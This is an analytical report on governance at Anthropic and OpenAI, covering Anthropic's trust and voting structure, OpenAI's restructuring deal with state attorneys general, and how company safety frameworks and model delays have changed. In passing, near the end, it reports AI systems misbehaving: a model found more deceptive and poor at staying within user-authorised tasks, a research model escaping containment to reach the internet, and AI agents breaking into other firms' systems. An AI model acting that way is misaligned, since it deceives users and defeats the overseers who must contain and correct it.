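One of the Trust's four seats may have belonged to a founder. Kingston first assumed that the Trust had appointed Liddell, then concluded that Anthropic had more probably counted Daniela Amodei, its president, as a Trust director. If so, the trustees might have to remove her from the board to get a majority that would support them in a dispute with the founders. thezvi also warns that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the others under the new rules. If the trustees cannot fill that seat freely, they control three of seven votes,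 no more than the founders.

The trustees cannot order a delay themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive. They would have to replace any of their directors who disagreed with them, and the new directors would then have to win a board vote. That could take weeks, which may be too slow to stop the release of a finished model.

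Angry shareholders could still file a derivative suit, which they would probably lose, or seek a friendly buyer. But a takeover needs the consent of those who hold the votes. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

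thezvi, after reading the S-1, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The founders' ordinary votes are not enough for this, because the Class F share does not count in elections for the Trust's seats. They would have to change the Trust's rights in the charter. By default, Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, so the Trust could veto the change. An override therefore works only if the charter itself provides for one, as it did before the listing.

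There are good reasons to think it still does. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets special conditions for amending the Class T arrangement, though it does not list them. The Standard reports that the company has also planned for Class T's disappearance, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Class E would be a natural way to include employees in such a vote, since it covers only limited matters and carries no economic rights. But the S-1's cover page does not name those matters, and the effect of an override would depend heavily on the majority required. If it needed nearly all employees, it would be a safeguard for emergencies, but if it needed only half, the Trust's majority would depend on staff support.

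The old investor override almost certainly no longer exists in its original form, because it relied partly on separate votes by holders of preferred stock and the new structure consists of five classes of common stock. Outside investors cannot reach even a simple majority on any vote that includes the Class F share. If thezvi is right, the founders and their staff now hold a power that Anthropic's lawyers once described as a protection for investors.

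Employees might use their Class E votes more cautiously than investors would. thezvi says they receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff with the most votes have given up the most personal wealth. The votes also expire with the Class F share. After that, the Trust would face neither a founder majority nor an employee vote, and thezvi expects it to run the company. On this reading, the Trust will be stronger after the founders leave than it is now.

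### Objections from investors and safety advocates

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, objects that mission guardians can harm investors. His example in Fortune (2026) is Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose parent company, Unilever, had agreed to let an independent board oversee it. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories. Boycotts followed, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. Seven US states sold pension holdings worth nearly $1 billion. Fried complained that the board's members could do as they liked and that Unilever could not easily remove them.

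The dispute cannot explain the whole fall, because Unilever also warned that month about rising costs. Anthropic's Trust is also more limited than Fried's example. It chooses directors but does not make business decisions, and its directors must consider shareholders' returns. Investors who bought in the listing could read about the arrangement beforehand and pay less for the shares if they disliked it. But Fried's point about removal still applies, because the trustees choose their own successors and public shareholders have no say.

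Safety advocates worry instead that "the long-term benefit of humanity" is vague enough to justify moving fast. Morley et al. report that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who shares that belief can see almost any release as serving the mission. According to thezvi, the business plan in Anthropic's S-1 centers on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and Anthropic argues that it will lose to rivals without it. A board could approve that plan for commercial reasons or to serve the mission, and a court would accept either explanation.

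Defenders of the PBC form can argue that a stricter duty would be worse. Nobody knows precisely which delays make AI safer, and a rule that judges could apply easily might force the company to stop useful safety research or leave the market to less careful rivals. This is a good argument for giving directors discretion, but that discretion means the PBC form does little to protect the mission if they misjudge the risk, so the choice of directors matters more than the wording of their duty.

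Founder control draws criticism from both sides. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to insulate its leaders, who had never had extra votes before, from outside shareholders. Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times notes that Anthropic's plan spreads the power over seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrated it in Musk. A group of seven is less likely to act on one person's impulse, but these seven left OpenAI together and have stayed together for more than five years, so they may well agree when an outsider would object.

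Another weakness is the trustees' limited expertise in AI safety. The S-1 describes them as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In mid-2026 Kingston found only three trustees: Shah, who works in global health, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In Kingston's view, they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger of people losing control of AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, an original trustee, left in 2024. Bernanke endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI could kill everyone, which suggests concern about the problem but not technical knowledge of it. The physicist Christopher Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, joined the trustees in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

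A trustee can choose a good director without knowing how to run safety tests. But someone has to be able to recognise a weak test or a misleading summary, and the Trust's appointments to the board have not supplied that expertise. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, who have experience in medicine and government. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. Anthropic already has one voluntarily, and the committee's membership suggests that such a law would achieve little unless it also required relevant expertise.

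### The founders' commercial judgement

Anthropic's mission is about as well protected from public shareholders as a listed company's can be. It is much less protected from the founders' own judgement, and the founders have large financial stakes in the company. Financial Express lists 241 million to 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options and stock awards. At the offer price, each holding was worth about $20 billion before any cost of exercising the options, and together the holdings came to about 9% of the company.

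Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, The Straits Times reports. A founder who kept the other 20% would have about $4 billion. If the share price fell by 10%, the founder would lose about $400 million and the charities about $1.6 billion. So the founders, like the staff, still have a reason to protect the share price after making their pledges.

The founders also have a formal role in choosing who oversees them. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a controlled company and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic uses this exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on its nominating committee, according to The Standard. The trustees still have the final say over the directors they elect.

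Nobody outside the company has seen the Trust overrule the founders. Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's postponement of a model in autumn 2026, so the postponement did not show whether the trustees could impose a delay that he opposed. If the trustees tried to, the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's employees also have votes that could help the founders overrule the Trust.

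## What did state attorneys general secure when OpenAI restructured?

OpenAI had to negotiate its structure with the attorneys general of Delaware and California because it began as a charity, and a charity cannot simply give its assets to investors.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its stated goal was to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Ties Up Loose Ends as Wall Street Awaits IPO*, but donations could not pay for the research OpenAI's directors had in mind.

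In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), investors and employees in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a certain multiple of their investment, and any value above that went to the nonprofit, whose directors controlled the subsidiary. OpenAI advised investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

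Later investors wanted ordinary shares. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt if the company did not become a for-profit business within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. That December it proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) in which the nonprofit would own a significant stake but give up control.

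The attorneys general could go to court to stop the restructuring. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, even if incorporated elsewhere. Control of OpenAI's business was one of the nonprofit's most valuable assets, so both offices had reason to ask what the public would get in return for it.

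Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of the restructuring in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, attributed the change to civic leaders and to talks with the two offices. Former employees, labour groups and Musk had also objected, but pressure from the attorneys general is the best explanation for the reversal because they had the clearest legal power to block the plan.

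OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the company's valuation reaches a milestone.

In exchange, the Foundation lost its claim to everything above the profit caps. In a simplified version of the old arrangement, investors and staff receive the company's value, V, up to their combined caps, C, and the Foundation receives the remaining V − C. Under the new arrangement, it receives 0.26V. The Foundation therefore does worse under the new terms if OpenAI becomes worth more than C / 0.74, or about 1.35 times the combined caps, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

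The nonprofit's board also lost its sole power to decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That decision would in effect have ended the partnership with Microsoft. An independent panel must now confirm any such decision, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported.

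### What OpenAI agreed to

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is the most detailed public statement of the terms. Delaware published a similar list of commitments.

The Foundation's special Class N stock, not its 26% stake, gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.

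Fried and Reiter found one limit on the Foundation's control of the board. Under the company's charter, holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. In October 2025 those shares made up 74% of the company, so a removal required the holders of 49.3%. Investors and staff other than Microsoft held only 47% and could not remove a director without Microsoft. Even if a director were removed, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

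On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary rule for a PBC. If delaying a dangerous model would cost $3 billion, OpenAI's directors must ignore that loss, whereas Anthropic's must weigh it against the danger.

The rule depends on what counts as a safety issue. The agreement includes everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does, but does not define the term further. Postponing a model that failed a safety test clearly counts. It is less clear whether moving computing power from safety research to a new product does, and the directors themselves would judge that first. A director could also argue that the mission favours a quick release, because a delay would keep useful technology from the public.

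The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. This power is valuable because OpenAI writes those thresholds and could loosen them. The agreement also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

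California also obtained several ways to monitor OpenAI:

| Duty | Detail |
|---|---|
| Notice of major changes | 21 days before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California |
| Notice about the safety committee | Before any material change to its authority |
| Meetings | Senior company staff quarterly, or more often if needed; members of a Foundation committee twice a year |
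| Public reporting | At least once a year, on progress toward the mission |
| Expert review | The attorney general can hire experts to study a major change, at the Foundation's expense |

Delaware separately obtained advance notice of significant governance changes. An attorney general who opposed a change could not veto it and would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to intervene. 21 days' notice is short compared with the year that Delaware's original review took. The California agreement sends disputes to a court in San Francisco but sets no fines for a breach.

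Some of the terms served California more than OpenAI's mission. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. That commitment protects jobs and tax revenue, though it also keeps the company close to the regulator that supervises it.

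### Too little control or too much?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is an obvious counterexample, but his return within days supports Weissman's broader doubt about the nonprofit's control.

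The overlap between the two boards is a more specific weakness. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the PBC's board. If the Foundation had to overrule the company, those seven would be overruling a board they belonged to. By October 2026 the overlap was nine of eleven, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The review also cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The agreement requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

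*OpenAI Report Card* also claims that the Foundation must properly staff its safety committee, but the California agreement contains no such duty. The agreement does require the company to provide staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The committee could therefore have a large staff if the Foundation's directors wanted one.

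Fried and Reiter worry that the Foundation could do too much. They argue that self-appointed mission guardians can defeat their own mission as well as harm investors. After Ben & Jerry's announced that it would withdraw from the occupied Palestinian territories, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. At OpenAI, the 2023 crisis left Altman in charge, and several safety-minded researchers later quit. Fried and Reiter conclude that the 2025 terms preserve this risk because they again let self-selected directors put the mission ahead of profit.

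They do not expect another crisis soon. OpenAI presumably chose its new directors partly because they would behave differently from the old ones, and the Foundation now gains when the company grows. Because rivals have caught up, holding OpenAI back would also protect the public less than it once would have. If a project were halted, its engineers could take it to another company.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule. A law firm's finding that safety concerns did not cause Altman's dismissal also weakens the OpenAI case, and the board might have kept more support if it had explained itself better. But the point about engineers applies to the safety committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model but has no power to keep its staff from building a similar one elsewhere. No one appears to have published a reply to the paper.

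Fried is also concerned that OpenAI will reopen the agreement, and told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. California's agreement makes this fairly easy, since the two parties can end it by written consent and the text does not require court approval. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor might be more willing to agree. OpenAI would still have to deal with Delaware separately and get the Foundation's consent to change the company's charter. That consent may not be much of an obstacle, since so many directors sit on both boards.

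### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded xAI, sued in 2024. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had used his donations while betraying the charity's purpose. He sought up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. He also wanted OpenAI returned to nonprofit form and Altman removed. In April 2026 OpenAI warned both attorneys general that the case could undermine their agreements.

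A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The verdict left the 2025 terms in place, but the jury did not decide whether OpenAI was complying with them, because Musk's complaint concerned earlier promises. Court filings in the case showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Reporting under the agreement had not made these holdings public. The agreement requires policies on conflicts of interest, but it does not require OpenAI to publish its directors' outside holdings.

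### Use of the powers since 2025

The agreement's most visible effect is on the OpenAI Foundation's board. It gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who serves only the Foundation. Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, and was also put on the safety committee. The Foundation probably added a separate director by then because of the deadline, but it may have chosen a safety expert more because of the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

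Christiano's arrival did less to separate the two boards than it might have. OpenAI had said that an existing director would switch to serving only on the Foundation's board, leaving six of eight directors on both boards. Instead, the Foundation added Christiano and two more directors who also joined the PBC's board.

There is no public sign that the safety committee has ever halted a release or that the Foundation has removed a PBC director. A committee can have influence without a formal order, since managers may drop a plan they expect it to reject. But the safety committee's authority over OpenAI's safety practices was already in place at the time of the Hugging Face break-in and did not prevent it.

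In November 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the break-in (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The suit relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, apparently not on the agreement, and those laws allow him to seek penalties and court-ordered changes. Other states can also bring consumer-protection cases, and 42 attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI in June (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026), but only Delaware and California negotiated the charity's terms.

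### What a listing would change

A public listing would not by itself weaken the Foundation's control. The campaigner Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board through its Class N stock. Her coalition has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose what this could cost investors.

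If OpenAI went public, shareholders could more easily sue over how its directors balance competing interests. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, an investor now needs about $25 billion of stock to bring such a suit, but would then need only $2 million. A suit over a safety delay would probably still fail, because the charter forbids directors to consider profit in such decisions.

A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares. At the same valuation, a 26% stake is worth $325 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost the Foundation $32.5 billion that it could have spent on grants. Selling the stake would therefore remove one reason to avoid an expensive safety decision. The Foundation would then have control but no financial interest, like Anthropic's Trust.

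### Supervised and self-designed control

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The Trust elects a majority |
| Separation from the company's board | Nine of eleven Foundation directors sit on both | No trustee is a director |
| Profit in safety decisions | Directors must ignore it | Directors must balance it against the mission |
| Halting a release | The Foundation's safety committee can order it | The trustees cannot order it |
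| Outside enforcement | Attorneys general and shareholders | Shareholders |

Fried told Gioino that nobody chose OpenAI's arrangement as the best option, whereas Anthropic could have adopted any structure it liked. OpenAI's arrangement nevertheless ended up with the stronger legal powers. The attorneys general were bargaining for the public and could withhold their consent, while founders who design their own limits have reason to leave themselves some freedom.

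Anthropic's trustees have weaker powers but are more independent, because they neither run the company nor hold a stake in it. Jennings and Bonta could have insisted on similar separation in 2025, when OpenAI needed their consent to complete the deal, but they accepted two separate directors.

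## Have safety commitments weakened as commercial stakes grew?

Directors who are free to delay a dangerous model still need a rule for when to do so, and AI companies write such rules into their safety frameworks. These commitments have become weaker, as Anthropic has withdrawn its unconditional 2023 promise to pause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both made allowance for rivals that take less care. But Anthropic and OpenAI have become somewhat more cautious in practice, and both held back models in 2026, when they had far more money at stake than in 2023.

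### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels, and set security measures and limits on use for each level. Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its models reached a level before it could meet that level's requirements. The policy allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that disaster was imminent.

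Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to hold back a new model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon if the company's filters could not yet prevent this. The requirement applied even if a rival was already selling an equally dangerous model.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic no longer promises to follow alone.

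Anthropic's own plans can differ greatly from its recommendations for AI developers. If a model could replace the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the model's developer make it unlikely that even well-funded groups could steal or misuse it. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threats and share recommendations with policymakers.

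Anthropic has also made many smaller changes, some looser and some stricter:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
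| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to keep risk acceptable | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer staff see complete risk reports | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

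The timing of the May 2025 change is the most suspicious. Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 standard eight days before first applying it to a model. It argued that theft by insiders adds little to the danger, because people who want a biological weapon are more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. The argument is reasonable, but the timing gives outsiders reason to wonder whether Anthropic could have met the old standard.

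In July 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for when AI "dramatically" accelerates AI research. The April version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. If AI doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it, only the April threshold would be met. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady overall pace does not indicate.

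### When Anthropic must now delay

The threshold matters because Anthropic now promises to delay only in connection with "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross it. A model also crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. An appendix on competitors sets out the promises:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
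| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

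These promises do not cover the most likely danger. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are within a few months of one another, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all its rivals are careful. It would "strongly consider" a pause but could decide against one.

In the 10 November 2026 amendment to its S-1, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly show that no competitor would soon catch up.

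If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models create the danger anyway, the policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report. This gives the trustees something close to a veto in such cases, which they lack under the company's charter. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve the report themselves. The board must consult the trustees before changing the policy, but it doesn't need their approval.

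### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's allowances for rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated the risk remaining after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it was rated medium or below, and would continue developing it only if it was rated high or below. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced these ratings with two capability levels, High and Critical. Models with High capability need sufficient safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability also need them during development.

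The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI starts with a duty and may relax it after a rival acts. Anthropic has such a duty only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are all careful, so OpenAI's text is stricter on this point. Two companies with OpenAI's clause could not keep lowering their safety standards in response to each other indefinitely, because each would have to keep its standards higher than the other's. A third company without the clause could still lead both to lower their standards.

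OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Google DeepMind's allowance is vaguer than either. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it said it would pause development or release, or add further protocols, if a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify what evidence it would need about those organisations, or a minimum it would keep to regardless of what others did.

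### What compliance scores measure

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence from its own publications up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and eleven scored zero on this measure.

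A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to publish how it protects its model weights. A full score doesn't show that the commitment changed the company's behavior, because the company might have done the same without it.

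*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossibly high standard does not fully explain the low scores.

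The study also helps explain how a company can act less cautiously without breaking its framework. Many companies say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and several measure their risk against their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. They also found that some revisions weakened commitments without a clear justification.

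Anthropic ranked first in December 2025 and withdrew its unconditional promise in February 2026. The grade measured only what the framework contained at the time, so it could not have predicted the withdrawal. The researchers also did not test whether companies followed their frameworks.

### Delays and pauses

The companies' conduct gives a different picture. Anthropic's and OpenAI's known delays came at commercially awkward moments:

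| Decision | Length | Commercial circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet further before release, February 2025 | Almost a week | It was closing a funding round at a valuation above $61 billion |
| Anthropic holds back its Mythos model, February 2026 | About four months | It gave up much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (training by reward), August 2026 | Two weeks | Shareholders were unhappy with its losses |
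| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September 2026 | Eleven days | It was seeking new capital |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | Permanent; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November | It had planned an October release |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, announced 30 November 2026 | At least six weeks | It had listed its shares eleven days earlier |

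Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, under the old policy. Members of its safety team had warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei ordered more tests, which showed that the model was less capable than they had feared. He called the delay painful because of pressure from competitors. The episode shows that a funding round need not prevent a short delay, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held the model back for months.

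OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because the model was nearly ready to sell. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reported that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. A deceptive model would also have been a poor product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason for its decision as well as a safety one.

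In September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause led to a lasting change in practice, as OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet. But this change came only after containment had failed again, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic's November delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Amodei said the company wanted to improve security and alignment (making a model act as people intend), and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay "substantial" and said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

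The delay probably has little effect on the world's exposure to dangerous AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. A postponement this short makes sense if rivals keep working and Anthropic continues its smaller experiments. The delay could still be worthwhile for its other purpose, making Anthropic's next model safer and harder to steal.

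Critics doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two models ten days before its listing. The same critic accepts that the company probably did move the date, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its S-1, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

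Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining MSCI's global indexes, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, though it makes it hard to argue that they punished the company for it. Shareholders also knew about a delay from the S-1 before they bought, and may have already allowed for it in the price.

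thezvi objects to the strategy behind such delays. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and rivals then copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic must also race to build more powerful AI to have this influence, which encourages its rivals to race too. If Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate, the world gets faster development in exchange for safeguards that don't work well enough.

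### Competition, investors and the Pentagon

Competition is the best explanation for the weaker promises. Anthropic gives it as the reason, and it explains why the new conditions depend on what rivals do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also included clauses about rivals in their frameworks, although OpenAI is private and Google DeepMind belongs to a long-listed company with large profits. Pressure from a particular group of investors would not easily explain such similar clauses.

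Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before any careless rival had forced it to choose between safety and its place at the frontier. It admitted in the policy that this situation had "not yet arisen". Such a promise is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that moment approached. Its defenders can say that announcing the change early was more honest than breaking the promise later.

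No public evidence shows that investors asked for the change. Anthropic had closed a $30 billion funding round at a $380 billion valuation twelve days before it published version 3.0, so it did not still have to make the change to get that money. Investors may have influenced the decision indirectly, since their money gives the company more to lose if it falls behind. Without a lab that faced the same rivals but had no outside investors, the effects of investor pressure and competition cannot be fully separated.

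Other parts of the rewrite reflect what Anthropic had learned about the technology. It had found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid and that the science of testing was too immature for precise safety margins. These are good reasons to replace a list of controls with a requirement to argue that a model is safe, but they do not justify making that requirement depend on competitors.

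The dispute with the Pentagon peaked in the same week that Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 24 February, the day the new policy appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum. Anthropic rejected it, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security.

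Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

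Version 3.0 does not appear to have been a concession to the Pentagon, although it was released the day Anthropic received the Pentagon's ultimatum. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, and Anthropic kept them despite serious consequences. Anthropic's promise to pause training was a separate matter, and the company could hardly have rewritten its whole policy that same day.

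The government's wider attitude may have had more influence. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged Anthropic's concern sincere. Anthropic justifies dropping its promise by citing the lack of rules that would also bind its competitors, and the administration's hostility to such rules strengthened that argument.

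Public alarm explains the delays of autumn 2026 better than it explains the wording of the safety commitments. Several companies' AI agents had broken into other firms' systems, voters were pressing lawmakers to act, and Amodei, Musk and Altman had all called for safety work to catch up. Altman also gave safety as a reason for postponing OpenAI's listing. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after a failed test, one day before technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI safety, so it also had a political reason to appear careful. The published test result could have justified the cancellation by itself, so it is unclear how much public pressure contributed.

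### The White House accord

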